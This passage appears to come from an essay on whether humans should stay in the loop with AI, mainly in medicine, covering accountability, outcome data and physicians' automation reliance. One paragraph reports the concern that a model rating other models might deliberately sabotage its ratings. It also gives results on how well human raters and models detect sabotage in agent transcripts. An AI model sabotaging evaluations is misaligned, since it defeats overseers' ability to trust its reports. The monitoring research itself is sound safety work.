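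The physician Sumant Ranji makes a related objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that better scores for diagnosis or following guidelines don't necessarily mean better health. His example is the Kenyan trial in which AI improved clinicians' written plans without measurably reducing treatment failures. That trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it did not test AI alone. But it shows why a hospital would need data on patients' outcomes before concluding that the doctor was the problem.

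### Values and accountability

Some people would keep humans involved even if doing so never improved accuracy. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and questioned whether a diagnostic test by itself counts as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases. He disagrees with the JAMA essay mainly about how much else doctors provide and how long patients will value it.

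Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that an AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome of a treatment, however accurate it becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). This is a good reason for a person to answer for the decision, but not necessarily for that person to check every case. A hospital's managers could answer for the choice to use an AI and for auditing its results. Holding a doctor responsible for errors she has no realistic chance of catching would again raise Green's objection about scapegoats.

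Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that people are by definition the source of information about human values. They expect AI to need human input in new situations, partly because values change. A commenter replied that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide and use that prediction instead of convening the committee.

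Using models to predict people's decisions would remove much routine consultation, but someone would still have to test the predictions against what people actually decide, especially on unfamiliar questions. That is far less work than reviewing every output. In breast screening, for instance, people could decide how many false recalls are acceptable for each cancer found, without having to read every mammogram. Margondai and colleagues likewise expect human work to move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems, though they find little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far.

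Jain and colleagues add a reason specific to AI safety. A model that rates other models might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and institutions have much more experience of guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. Human review helps with this only if people can recognise sabotage. Shi and colleagues' raters judged about 100 transcripts of agents that might have been sabotaging their work. The raters were right 61% of the time, while the two models were right 69% and 72% of the time. Picking whichever answer was right, the raters' or the model's, would have raised accuracy to about 84% with either model, so the raters noticed some things that the models missed.

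### When the AI meets conditions it cannot handle

People might also add value as a safeguard when the AI fails. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

The physicians were 9 points less accurate than the AI when it worked well, but they got 58% of cases right when it got none right. At those rates, human review of an AI that alternated between the two states would raise average accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about 13% of cases. This figure is only a rough guide, because the failure in the study was unusually abrupt and 38% of the participants were still in training. Asking physicians to form their own view first did not help. In the final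 block, those asked to do this scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

A reviewer can do more good by reporting a failing system than by correcting individual cases, because a report could protect every later patient. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.
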